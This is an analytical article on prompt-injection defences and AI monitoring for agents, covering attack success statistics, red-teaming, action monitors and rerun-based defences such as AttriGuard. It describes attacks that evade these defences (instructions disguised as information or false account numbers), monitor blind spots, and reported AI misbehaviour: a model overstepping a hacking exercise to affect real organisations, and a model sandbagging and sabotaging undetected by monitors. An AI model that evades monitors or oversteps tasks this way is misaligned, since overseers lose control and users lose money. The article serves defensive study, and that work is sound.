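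In October, OpenAI published results showing that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The other 2.87 percent of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. That is a modest improvement if the two tests were alike. Nearly all the remaining failures involve indirect attacks, the kind that threatens an accounts agent.

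A single test is not a sound basis for ranking models, because another test can reverse the order. GPT-5.6 comes in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna. Luna was the safest in OpenAI's own indirect tests, where 3.77 percent of attacks succeeded against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. The order was reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against Sol, 30.4 percent against Terra and 43.9 percent against Luna.

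Anthropic's own models show the same problem. Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6 percent after 15 attempts. But when the models used a web browser without safeguards, 29.7 percent of attempts to hijack Mythos 5 succeeded, eight times the rate for Opus 5.

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack on either model succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, about 2.3 percent of situations could still be vulnerable. The commissioned test of Auto Mode had also produced a zero. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini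 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but that doesn't invalidate the attacks that succeeded.

### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen equal chances

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

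For Opus 5, p is 0.2 percent and k is 15, so the formula gives 3.0 percent, but the reported figure is 2.0 percent. Rounding doesn't explain the difference. A published p of 0.2 percent could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 percent, and the formula gives 2.2 to 3.7 percent for that range.

The gap is wider for weaker models and longer attacks. The table also includes figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That benchmark used only very strong attacks, so a single attempt succeeded far more often than in the public competition.

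| Model | Attempts | One attempt succeeds | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula goes wrong because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks on one task in 30 succeed 6 percent of the time and attacks on the other 29 never succeed. The average success rate is then 0.2 percent per attempt. An attacker who makes 15 attempts at each task has a 1 − 0.94^15, or about 60 percent, chance of succeeding on the weak one, which works out to 2.0 percent of all tasks. That matches the Opus 5 result, although many other mixtures would too. Whenever tasks differ like this, the formula predicts too many successes, because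 extra attempts add no successes on tasks where attacks never work or where the attacker has already succeeded.

In an example Anthropic published, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts to hijack Opus 5 on each of 14 computer-use tasks. It succeeded 15 times in 2,800 attempts, or 0.54 percent, and every success was on the same task. If every attempt had had the same chance, Shade would have succeeded at least once on about nine of the tasks. The success rate was 7.5 percent on one task and zero on the other 13, so the average doesn't describe any of them. A company that wants Opus 5 to pay its invoices needs to know whether that work is more like the task where Shade succeeded or the 13 where it failed.

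CAISI's five hijacking tasks show the same pattern. Their average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If each attempt at every task had an independent 57 percent chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always include a success, so at least one task must have stayed hard despite the repeated attempts.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on its text as well as the task. Only 0.5 to 1.3 percent of attempts on the Claude models worked in the Gray Swan competition. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked on a Claude model, at least half worked on the same model again. An outsider who finds a text that works can stop guessing and send it to every company that uses the same agent.

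The formula can also err in the other direction. A benchmark's attacks are fixed, but a person who learns from each failure may do better on the fifteenth attempt than on the first. In the competition, successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and a few other models began to rise faster after between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing methods that had worked. For most of the competition, however, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts.

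The competition's averages are less certain than they look. Its 95 percent confidence interval for tool use, 4.68 to 4.96 percent, would be reasonable if the tens of thousands of attempts were independent. But they came from 464 people who often reused their own texts, so another group of attackers could easily produce an average well outside that range.

### Red teams for hijacking and for misalignment

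A red team that tests for hijacking is a good stand-in for a criminal who emails the accounts agent, even when the red team is a program such as Shade, because both attack by writing text. The red team usually has better information, because it sees at once whether an attack worked and can try again without risk of being caught. A criminal may hear nothing unless the money arrives, and every failed email gives someone at the company another chance to notice.

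The competition and the system cards don't help a company estimate how often it will be attacked, and its losses depend heavily on that rate. If a malicious email has a 0.5 percent chance of diverting a payment, a company that receives 10 such emails a month would lose a payment about once every 20 months, while one that receives 1,000 would lose about five a month.

A success rate also counts small harms the same as large ones. CAISI's 57 percent average covers five tasks. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The organisers of these tests usually choose the harmful action in advance, so the tests don't show what harm an outsider would choose, or what an attacker could do over several exchanges with the agent.

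In tests for misalignment, the model itself has to be the adversary. One approach is to put the model in a tempting situation and watch what it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, although no outsider was steering it.

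With only 43 runs, the underlying rate for this exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. The result doesn't establish that Mythos 5 had a hostile aim, because a model can overstep while trying too hard to finish the job it was given. Such rates also depend heavily on the situation. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs, a rate it considers comparable to Mythos 5's. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one run of a hacking exercise contains many outputs, but the difference is still large enough to matter.

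Testers also instruct models to act as adversaries, because observation alone produces few cases and a control protocol has to hold up against a model that is trying to beat it. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the company's monitors missed. These tests measure what a model can do when told to. In other tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

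Both approaches can give the wrong answer if the model recognises the test. A model that would steal from a real company might behave well when it suspects that someone is watching. A model instructed to steal might treat the exercise as a game and put in less effort, or take more risks, than a hostile model would. Opus 5 said it suspected a test less often than Anthropic's other recent models did. That is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic doesn't know why, and its analysis of the model's internal activity found cases where the model was aware of being graded but didn't mention it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

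Hijacking tests have less of this problem. If a model ignores a planted email because it looks like a test, the red team sees the attack fail and writes a better email. Artificial scenarios can still distort the results, but the direction is hard to know. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios, which drew on records of real coding sessions. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these scenarios may have looked more like developers' safety training material. If so, attacks may succeed more often on unusual tasks, which developers haven't trained for, than they did on the coding tasks.

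A model told to play the adversary resembles a hijacked model in that its hostile aim came from text. But that text came from the people running the test, whom the model has good reason to obey. An outsider's email works only if the model follows it despite being trained to disregard instructions in its mail, and the most robust models almost never do. Red teams that instruct the model skip this step, so their tests measure how much damage a hostile agent could do, but not how likely an agent is to become hostile, whether through an email or on its own.

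## Monitors that judge what an agent does

A monitor can catch an agent only once it starts to misbehave, and by then it may not matter whether an email or the model's training caused the misbehaviour. If the accounts agent is about to send £18,400 to a stranger, the monitor should flag the payment either way. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) make this argument in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* and tested part of it on about 6,200 transcripts.

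### View, cadence and score

A monitor's designers have to decide what input it gets, when it checks and how it scores the agent's behavior. Pramod and colleagues call these the monitor's view, cadence and scoring function. The view might be the agent's latest message or the whole conversation, and the monitor might check every action or only once at the end.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Auto Mode, the automatic safety check in Anthropic's coding agent, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and it checks each potentially damaging action before allowing it to run. OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use receives the agents' reasoning as well as their tool use, but it reviews a session only after the session ends, within 30 minutes, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports.

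Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score is flagged. A lower threshold catches more thefts but also delays more legitimate payments. Checking more often also adds false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 26 percent of harmless tasks that are 30 messages long.

Auto Mode shows the trade-off in practice. Its first stage is quick and errs towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests it flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. With both stages running, false positives fell to 0.4 percent, but misses rose to 17 percent. (With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30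 percent.)

Researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC, to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful transcripts flagged against the share of harmless ones flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three thefts score 9, 8 and 4, and three honest payments score 5, 3 and 2. The theft scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

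A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. One of the Oxford team's monitors had an AUC of 0.91 on one threat but gave 15 percent of harmless transcripts the highest possible score. Any threshold that let it flag anything would also flag those harmless transcripts.

### The argument for watching actions

Pramod and colleagues claim that a monitor's task, catching the agent doing something dangerous, "is invariant to where the danger originated". They reason that an attempt to hijack an agent does harm only if the agent acts on it. For example, an email that asks for £18,400 costs the company nothing until the agent pays.

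Control researchers watch the agent's actions because a misaligned agent is the only source of harm in their setting. Defenders against prompt injection can instead look for the attacker's message. Pramod and colleagues think watching the agent is still better, and they treat control as the special case with no attacker's message.

Anthropic's engineers reached much the same view. They list four reasons a coding agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has hijacked it, or it is misaligned. The response is to block the action in all four cases. They tuned Auto Mode on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because they had examples of those.

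The argument is right that a monitor should look at what the agent does, but it leaves two problems. First, whether a payment is harmful depends on what the company wanted and who really owns the account, so the monitor needs a reliable source for both. Second, the same task can be much harder against one adversary than against another.

### The Oxford benchmark

For the injection half of the benchmark, Pramod and colleagues started with logs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that CAISI also used. They generally cut each log where the agent read the planted text. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, then wrote up to three endings. The agent obeys the planted text and finishes the user's task in one, obeys it and abandons the task in another, and ignores it and finishes the task in the third. This produced 1,881 harmful transcripts and 947 harmless ones.

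The other half covers decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. There are 582 transcripts of these attacks, with a median of seven parts, and 583 harmless transcripts with a similar structure. Another 582 transcripts mix unrelated harmless requests between the parts of the attack. In a further 1,644, the agent refuses partway through.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, which differed mainly in how much of the conversation the monitor could see and what it had to judge. A content-framed monitor rates how malicious the conversation looks. An action-framed monitor rates the agent's latest action and uses the rest of the conversation only as context, if it can see it. The table gives results for four monitors, all running on Gemma 4. The "caught" columns show what each monitor caught with false positives limited to 10 percent.

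| Monitor | Split requests: AUC | Split requests: caught | Injection: AUC | Injection: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-framed, sees whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Action-framed, sees whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Action-framed, sees quotes from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |
| Action-framed, sees latest message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |

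Changing the framing of the whole-conversation monitor lowered its AUC on split requests by 0.008 and raised its AUC on injection from near chance to near perfect. The effect doesn't depend on Gemma judging its own writing, since the same change raised the AUC on injection from 0.69 to 0.99 when Alibaba's Qwen3.6 was the monitor.

The figure of 0.52 is less bad than it looks, because every transcript in the injection half contains planted text, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignores it. A content-framed monitor that always spots the planted text will flag harmful and harmless transcripts alike and score no better than chance. Its flags on the harmless transcripts count as false alarms because the attacks failed, even though it detected them correctly.

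That scoring is still reasonable if the aim is to stop bad payments. Single attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. At that rate, a flawless detector of planted text would raise about 500 alarms for each successful hijacking. A company might want to know about the other 499 attempts, but wouldn't want to stop work for each one.

Judging content also leads to mistakes when nobody is attacking. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many detectors treat any instruction in outside text as malicious, although harmless text is full of instructions, such as a grammar tool advising a writing assistant to simplify long sentences. For the accounts agent, it could be a supplier asking for the invoice number as the payment reference. The paper's own detector separates instructions that conflict with the user's task from those that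 support it, and it did substantially better than earlier ones. Some of the weakness therefore comes from crude detectors, but even a perfect detector of this kind couldn't show whether the agent obeyed a malicious instruction.

Guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe, also performed poorly on injection. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 on split requests but 0.80 on injection, and Qwen3Guard had 0.90 and 0.63. Their categories cover harmful content, but none covers an assistant following an instruction that its user never gave.

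The monitor's size affected detection of injections much more than detection of split requests. Pramod and colleagues ran the action-framed, whole-conversation monitor on four sizes of Qwen3.5. The largest caught 99.8 percent of injections and the smallest caught 46.3 percent. For split requests, catch rates ranged only from 77.9 to 94.9 percent. The small model's poor detection of injections is a problem for control protocols, which often use a weak trusted model as the monitor.

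### The harm window

A monitor's flag is most useful if it comes in time to prevent harm. Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window" as running from the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful to the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal.

In one transcript, a user gets an agent to steal a company's financial data in small steps. The agent drafts a fake security email at message 14, commits to sending it to employees at message 25, collects the passwords they send back, and sends the data to an outsider at message 68. A monitor's flag counts as on time if it comes between messages 25 and 68. A flag at message 14 is early because the draft hasn't harmed anyone yet, and a flag at message 71 is late.

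The median window is 10 messages long for split requests and 2 for injection. Those 2 are the message in which the agent decides to obey and the tool call that follows. The injection window is short partly because the researchers told Gemma to have the agent act on the planted text first. An attack that needed many steps or worked through the agent's memory could take much longer.

The action-framed, whole-conversation monitor put its first flag inside the window for 94.9 percent of injections but only 43.3 percent of split requests. The best monitor on split requests reached 49.5 percent. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the transcripts they were scoring. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the first monitor's rate was 94.0 percent on injections but 21.4 percent on split requests, and the other monitor's rate on split requests was 37.8 percent.

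Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. The team examined 21 of them and found that 18 were for preparation, such as drafting a phishing email. Most companies would welcome a warning before anyone sent the email, so the low scores on split requests probably understate how useful the monitors are.

Early flags can also be false alarms. In some transcripts, the agent refuses when it would otherwise have taken its first harmful action. On most of the models tested, action-framed monitors still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these transcripts because of what came before the refusal. Content-framed monitors did worse, usually scoring the refusal itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10.

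A monitor that reads sessions after they end cannot flag an attack in time to stop it. A monitor that runs alongside the agent has a better chance of stopping a plan that takes ten messages. But the two messages of a hijacking may be seconds apart, so the monitor can be sure of stopping the hijacking only if it holds each payment until it has finished checking.

A company that reviews its agents' actions only after the fact is better protected against misalignment than against hijacking, even if its monitor recognises both equally well. After one confirmed theft by a misaligned model, the company can withdraw every copy of that model, but blocking one outsider who hijacked an agent doesn't stop the next outsider from doing the same.

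### Neither threat is a misaligned model

The benchmark gives only indirect support for the idea that one monitor can catch both misaligned and hijacked agents, because none of its tests involve an agent with aims of its own. The adversary is an outsider in one half of the benchmark and the user in the other.

The agent in these transcripts is also unusually candid. Pramod and colleagues accepted a harmful injection transcript only if the agent, when it began to obey, named the attacker's target or said it was following the planted instruction. A hijacked agent may well be that open, since it has nothing to hide, whereas a misaligned agent would have good reason to make the payment look routine.

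Tests from control research suggest that this matters a lot. In SLEIGHT-Bench, which Pramod and colleagues cite, a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten tries at each, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. In Pramod and colleagues' own adversarial exercise, a model that could only reword existing transcripts got past the monitors in at most 5 of 40 cases. The two tests used different monitors and thresholds, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the researchers' explanation for the gap is convincing. A misaligned agent can choose actions that fit its cover story, while their adversary had to work around actions already in the transcript.

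A small check is more encouraging. The team hid the user's stated intentions in 50 harmful split-request transcripts, then hid the agent's commentary as well. The share flagged by a content-framed monitor rose from 70 percent to 72 percent after the first step and 84 percent after the second. The actions alone were apparently incriminating enough, which is what a monitor for misaligned agents needs. However, the team set the threshold using unaltered harmless transcripts, and hiding text might have raised the scores of harmless ones too.

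The benchmark has other weaknesses, even for the two threats it covers. One model wrote every ending and, for split requests, made up all the tools' results. All the injections follow a single, well-known template. AI raters decided where the harm began in the split-request transcripts, and when a model from another developer rated 40 of them, it chose exactly the same message in 27. The 10 percent limit on false positives is also loose, since many companies couldn't review one in ten of their harmless tasks. At 2 percent, a limit used in earlier control research, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat that ran on Gemma had no usable threshold.

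Auto Mode is a rare case of one monitor facing something like both adversaries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Some involved data theft and other safety threats, so they resemble what a misaligned agent might do. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

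In the published injection test, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Auto Mode. This was weak evidence about the monitor even before Rehberger's targeted attack cast doubt on it, because the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 percent of the time on average without Auto Mode. At that rate, fewer than one in 720 attempts would be expected to succeed with no monitor at all. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) adds that in a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent tried to stop the harmful code and Auto Mode blocked the agent from doing so.

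### When the monitor reads the planted text

Planted text that reaches a monitor can sway its verdict, even when the monitor is a trusted model. "Trusted" describes only the model's aims, and a model chosen because it is too weak to scheme may also be worse at resisting instructions in its input.

The Oxford results don't measure this risk. The best monitors could see the planted text, or quotes from it, but the template was written to influence only the agent. An outsider who knew about the monitor could write text meant to influence both.

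Some developers respond by keeping outside text away from the monitor. In Google's Chrome browser, a separate model must approve each action the agent proposes. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls that model a "high-trust" component. This trust depends on the model seeing only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so that a web page cannot influence it directly. A page might still influence it indirectly through what the agent passes on.

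Auto Mode goes further by hiding the agent's own prose from the monitor, as well as the results of its tools. Anthropic removes tool results because planted text arrives in them, and removes the prose so that the agent can't argue the monitor into a bad decision. The first measure is aimed at outsiders, and the second also protects against a misaligned agent. Showing the monitor less also improved its accuracy on overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to judge. When Anthropic hid the user's messages too, the monitor missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

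A monitor with a narrow view can't check some facts. If the monitor for the accounts agent sees only "pay what is due" and a payment of £18,400, it can't tell whether the account number came from the company's records or from this morning's email. The Oxford monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 81.5 percent of injections, while the one that saw everything caught 99.7 percent. The drop in detection would probably be smaller for a design like Auto Mode, which keeps the user's request. The company could reduce the drop by letting the monitor look up bank details itself, as long as neither outsiders nor the agent can edit them.

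Even the user's messages are less reliable when agents delegate to one another. If the payments agent sends a second agent a request, it appears to the second agent's monitor where a user's message normally would, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks a task when one agent hands it to another, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results are returned, in case something that agent read has hijacked it.

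A monitor that can't see an agent's reasoning will miss a misaligned agent whose plan shows only in that reasoning. Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitoring complementary. A company that runs both should let the monitor that sees more add flags but never cancel the isolated monitor's flags. Planted text that sways the monitor that sees more can then at worst suppress that monitor's own flags, so the pair will still catch everything the isolated monitor would catch alone. The pair will also raise more false alarms, because legitimate payments have to pass both monitors.

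## Rewriting text and tracing what caused an action

Some safeguards rewrite text instead of judging it. A second language model sits between the agent and the outside world and rewrites either what the agent is about to do or what it is about to read. The two approaches are easy to confuse, but only rewriting the agent's actions can do much about a misaligned agent.

### Rewriting the output, cleaning the input

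Output rewriting, such as the trusted editing that control researchers study, changes the agent's proposed action. Suppose the accounts agent proposes to send £18,400 to a stranger. An editor with access to the supplier records could replace the stranger's account number with the one on file. This correction doesn't depend on whether the wrong number came from an email or from the agent's own plans, so in principle it protects against both hijacking and misalignment.

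Input cleaning removes planted instructions from the emails before the agent reads them, which does nothing to stop a misaligned agent.

Both methods can lose information the company needs. If the paper supplier really has changed banks and the records are out of date, the editor will send the money to the old account. A cleaner that removes every instruction will also remove a supplier's request to split a payment in two, but a more lenient one may leave the thief's account number in the email as a plain fact.

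One defence in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, has a model rewrite outside text as "neutral, factual information only". *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which a model extracts only the data the task needs and checks it against an expected format. A check for an eight-digit account number would reject a command to send money, but it would accept a thief's eight-digit account number. When the agent needs a long passage of text, a separate module checks it. That module made more errors when its model reasoned for longer.

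*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested output rewriting and input cleaning side by side. Its Minimizer removes data the task doesn't need from the agent's tool requests, and its Sanitizer removes suspected instructions from tool results. The table gives results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated tasks.

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacked tasks where the attack succeeded |
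|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer (output) | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer (input) | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The Sanitizer looks better in every column, but only the Minimizer could help against a misaligned agent. The Minimizer also sees only the user's request, a description of the tool and the agent's proposed call, not the email, so planted text can reach it only through the agent, as the carry-over argument requires. Its weakness is that it mostly deletes things. It helped mainly when an attacker was trying to extract private data, and it would probably leave a wrong account number alone, since a payment needs an account number. An editor for the accounts agent would need a reliable record to correct the number from.

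The Sanitizer's zero percent attack success rate came from tests with well-known attacks. On the chat tasks, Bhagwatkar and colleagues then tried attacks disguised as trustworthy metadata, followed by attacks from a program that knew about the defence and revised its text over ten rounds. Together, these new attacks succeeded 30 percent of the time.

The amount of necessary information the Sanitizer removes is harder to measure. Nine tasks failed more often with the Sanitizer on, but only two failed because it had removed something necessary. In the other seven, the agent had the information and made a mistake. Flaws in AgentDojo also distort the figures for tasks under attack. In some cases the planted text overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent could not have completed the task under any defence. Fixing such cases, along with some overly strict scoring, raised an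 undefended agent's completion rate under one attack from 61 to 72 percent.

### AttriGuard's rerun

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent work from the original text and uses a cleaned version only to check its actions. After the agent reads an email and proposes an action, AttriGuard reruns the agent with a weakened version of the email and blocks the action if the agent doesn't propose it again.

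The idea is that outside text supplies only the details in honest work, but in a hijacking it also supplies the reason for acting. When the accounts agent pays a genuine invoice, it does so because the clerk asked, and it takes the details from the invoice. A planted email that hijacks the agent provides both the details and the reason for the payment. Rewriting outside text so that it keeps its facts but no longer gives instructions should therefore stop the hijacked payment without stopping the honest one.

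He and colleagues define this as a "control effect". Let p(c) be the probability that the agent proposes tool call c after reading the outside text as it stands, and let p₀(c) be the probability if the same text could inform the agent but not steer it. The control effect of the text on c is

log p(c) − log p₀(c).

Suppose a planted email raises the probability that an agent pays a stranger from 1 percent to 90 percent. The email's control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. If the probability was already 85 percent without the email, the control effect is about 0.06. Developers often don't reveal these probabilities to customers, and nobody knows how to remove all of a text's influence on the agent. AttriGuard therefore weakens the text as much as it can, runs the agent again and checks whether it makes the same call.

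The rerun copies the agent's earlier actions from the original run and lets the agent choose only the next one. Otherwise, the agent might look up purchase orders in a different sequence, and after a few steps the two runs would differ for harmless reasons. When the earlier actions are the same, a difference in the next action should come from the weakened text or from chance.

A separate model weakens the text at one of three levels. The first turns computer-readable structures into ordinary sentences, because an agent may be more inclined to act on text that looks like a tool call. The second also turns commands into reports, so an order to pay an invoice becomes a statement that the email asks for payment. The third also weakens the reasons given. For example, a claim that a payment is required to finish the task becomes a claim that the payment is relevant to it.

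| Setting, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76.5% | 69.6% | 12.2% |
| Level 2 (default) | 70.6% | 67.0% | 0% |
| Level 3 | 67.7% | 67.4% | 0% |
| Level 2, exact matches only | 64.7% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Agent works from the cleaned text | 61.8% | 54.4% | 0% |

The last row shows ordinary input cleaning, with which the agent completed the fewest tasks. Heavy cleaning can make an amount vague or drop a reference number. Those losses matter less in a rerun, which only has to show roughly what the agent would have done.

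The fourth row shows why AttriGuard accepts approximate matches. Two runs that weren't hijacked might label the same payment "Invoice 2207" and "Inv. 2207". AttriGuard first checks whether the rerun used the same tool, and blocks the call if it didn't. If the arguments also match, apart from formatting, it allows the call. If they differ, another model sees the user's request and both versions of the call, and decides whether the original call fits the request. It should accept the change in the label but not a change in the account number.

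A blocked call returns an empty result and a warning about prompt injection, and the agent carries on with its task.

### How well it works

Across four models, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four static attacks (fixed texts written without the defence in mind) to zero. He et al. report that utility fell by about 3 percent, token use roughly doubled, and tasks took about three times as long. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average time per task rose from 11 to 32 seconds, which hardly matters for a task like paying an invoice.

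The 3 percent figure covers a lot of variation. With AttriGuard, Gemini's completion rate on unattacked tasks rose from 58 to 67 percent, while Llama 3.3's fell from 60 to 54 percent. Llama did worst on travel tasks, where its completion rate fell by about 20 points. Those tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and each must pass a rerun. If each legitimate call had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, a task with 18 calls would have a 17 percent chance of at least one being wrongly blocked.

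To test AttriGuard against adaptive attacks, He and colleagues used a program that had information about how the defence worked and which calls it had blocked. The program had 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. With AttriGuard at its strictest level, the program succeeded on 6.6 percent of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 and 9.8 percent with Llama 3.3. Against the best competing defence in the Gemini test, it succeeded on 29.5 percent. Allowing 500 attempts per task didn't raise AttriGuard's 6.6 percent figure for Gemini, but that figure represents only four tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 percent.

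All the successful attacks were meant to make the agent visit a particular website. The planted text no longer contained orders, only a mention that the site had more information. Visiting the site was reasonable, so the agent made the same call in the rerun.

This should worry a company that pays invoices, because "our bank details have changed" is also information. He et al. exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text decide the action completely, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". After they removed these tasks and attacks that need no tool, 882 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases remained. A clerk who tells the agent to pay each invoice to whatever account the invoice lists is letting outside text decide in much the same way. AttriGuard has a better chance of stopping an attack if the clerk says to use the account on file, because an email can then change the account only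 by overriding that instruction.

### AgentSentry and ActGuard

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reruns the agent, but repairs the text instead of just blocking the call. After each tool result, it compares the agent's next action with and without the passages that look like orders to the agent. It finds those passages through further runs that replace the user's request with a fixed question about whether the outside text is meant to direct the agent. If the proposed action depends on the suspect passages, AgentSentry removes them and lets the agent continue.

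None of 949 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry with any of three models, and it intervened in 2 to 5 percent of harmless tasks. On a set of office tasks under attack, the agent completed 92 percent when the repair let it continue and 55 percent when AgentSentry only stopped it.

Zhang and colleagues also retested AttriGuard, a rival to their own system, using different models and AgentDojo's full set of attacks. The average success rate of the attacks was between 1.5 and 7.3 percent, depending on the model, and AttriGuard intervened in 21 to 26 percent of harmless tasks. That intervention rate is compatible with AttriGuard's small loss of utility, because an agent can often finish a task after a false block. With GPT-4o, AttriGuard intervened in 26 percent of harmless tasks, but the completion rate fell by only 5 points.

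The gap between the two systems was wider for attacks that unfolded over many steps, through delayed triggers, poisoned memory or text spread across several sources. These attacks succeeded in 11 of 96 cases against AgentSentry and 71 of 96 against AttriGuard. AgentSentry still has trouble with false facts. Zhang and colleagues designed adaptive attacks, 19 of which worked on an undefended agent. Two of those 19 also worked against AgentSentry, and both supplied a false recipient as ordinary-looking data.

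In *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the agent predicts at each step which tools it is likely to need next. If it then chooses a different tool, ActGuard looks for the outside passage that made this choice more likely relative to the expected one. It also searches earlier tool results for the source of the call's arguments, such as a web address or an account number. A verifier model has to confirm that a passage is malicious before ActGuard masks it and has the agent try again.

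Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which some outside instructions are legitimate. ActGuard reduced the attack success rate from 51.1 to 2.1 percent, and the agent completed 47.5 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 35.4 percent without a defence. The time per task roughly doubled. On one group of tasks, turning off the step that traces where a tool call's arguments came from raised the attack success rate from 3.0 to 24.5 percent. The accounts agent would depend heavily on that step, because it normally uses the payment tool and only the account number would be wrong.

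### The same test on a misaligned model

Suppose the supplier's email is genuine, but the accounts agent is misaligned and proposes to send the £18,400 to an account it chose. AttriGuard weakens the email and reruns the agent, which still has the same aim and proposes the same payment. The tool and the arguments match, so the payment goes through without the judging model checking it.

AttriGuard worked as designed. The email's control effect was close to zero, which correctly indicated that the email didn't cause the theft. But the company would be seriously mistaken to treat this result as evidence that the payment was safe.

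The other two systems fail in much the same way. AgentSentry can remove passages from the email, but the theft doesn't depend on them. ActGuard treats a payment as expected, and its search for the account number finds no malicious text to mask. All of these systems were designed on the assumption that the model is benign, so this isn't a design flaw, but a company worried about misalignment gains almost nothing from buying a better defence of this kind.

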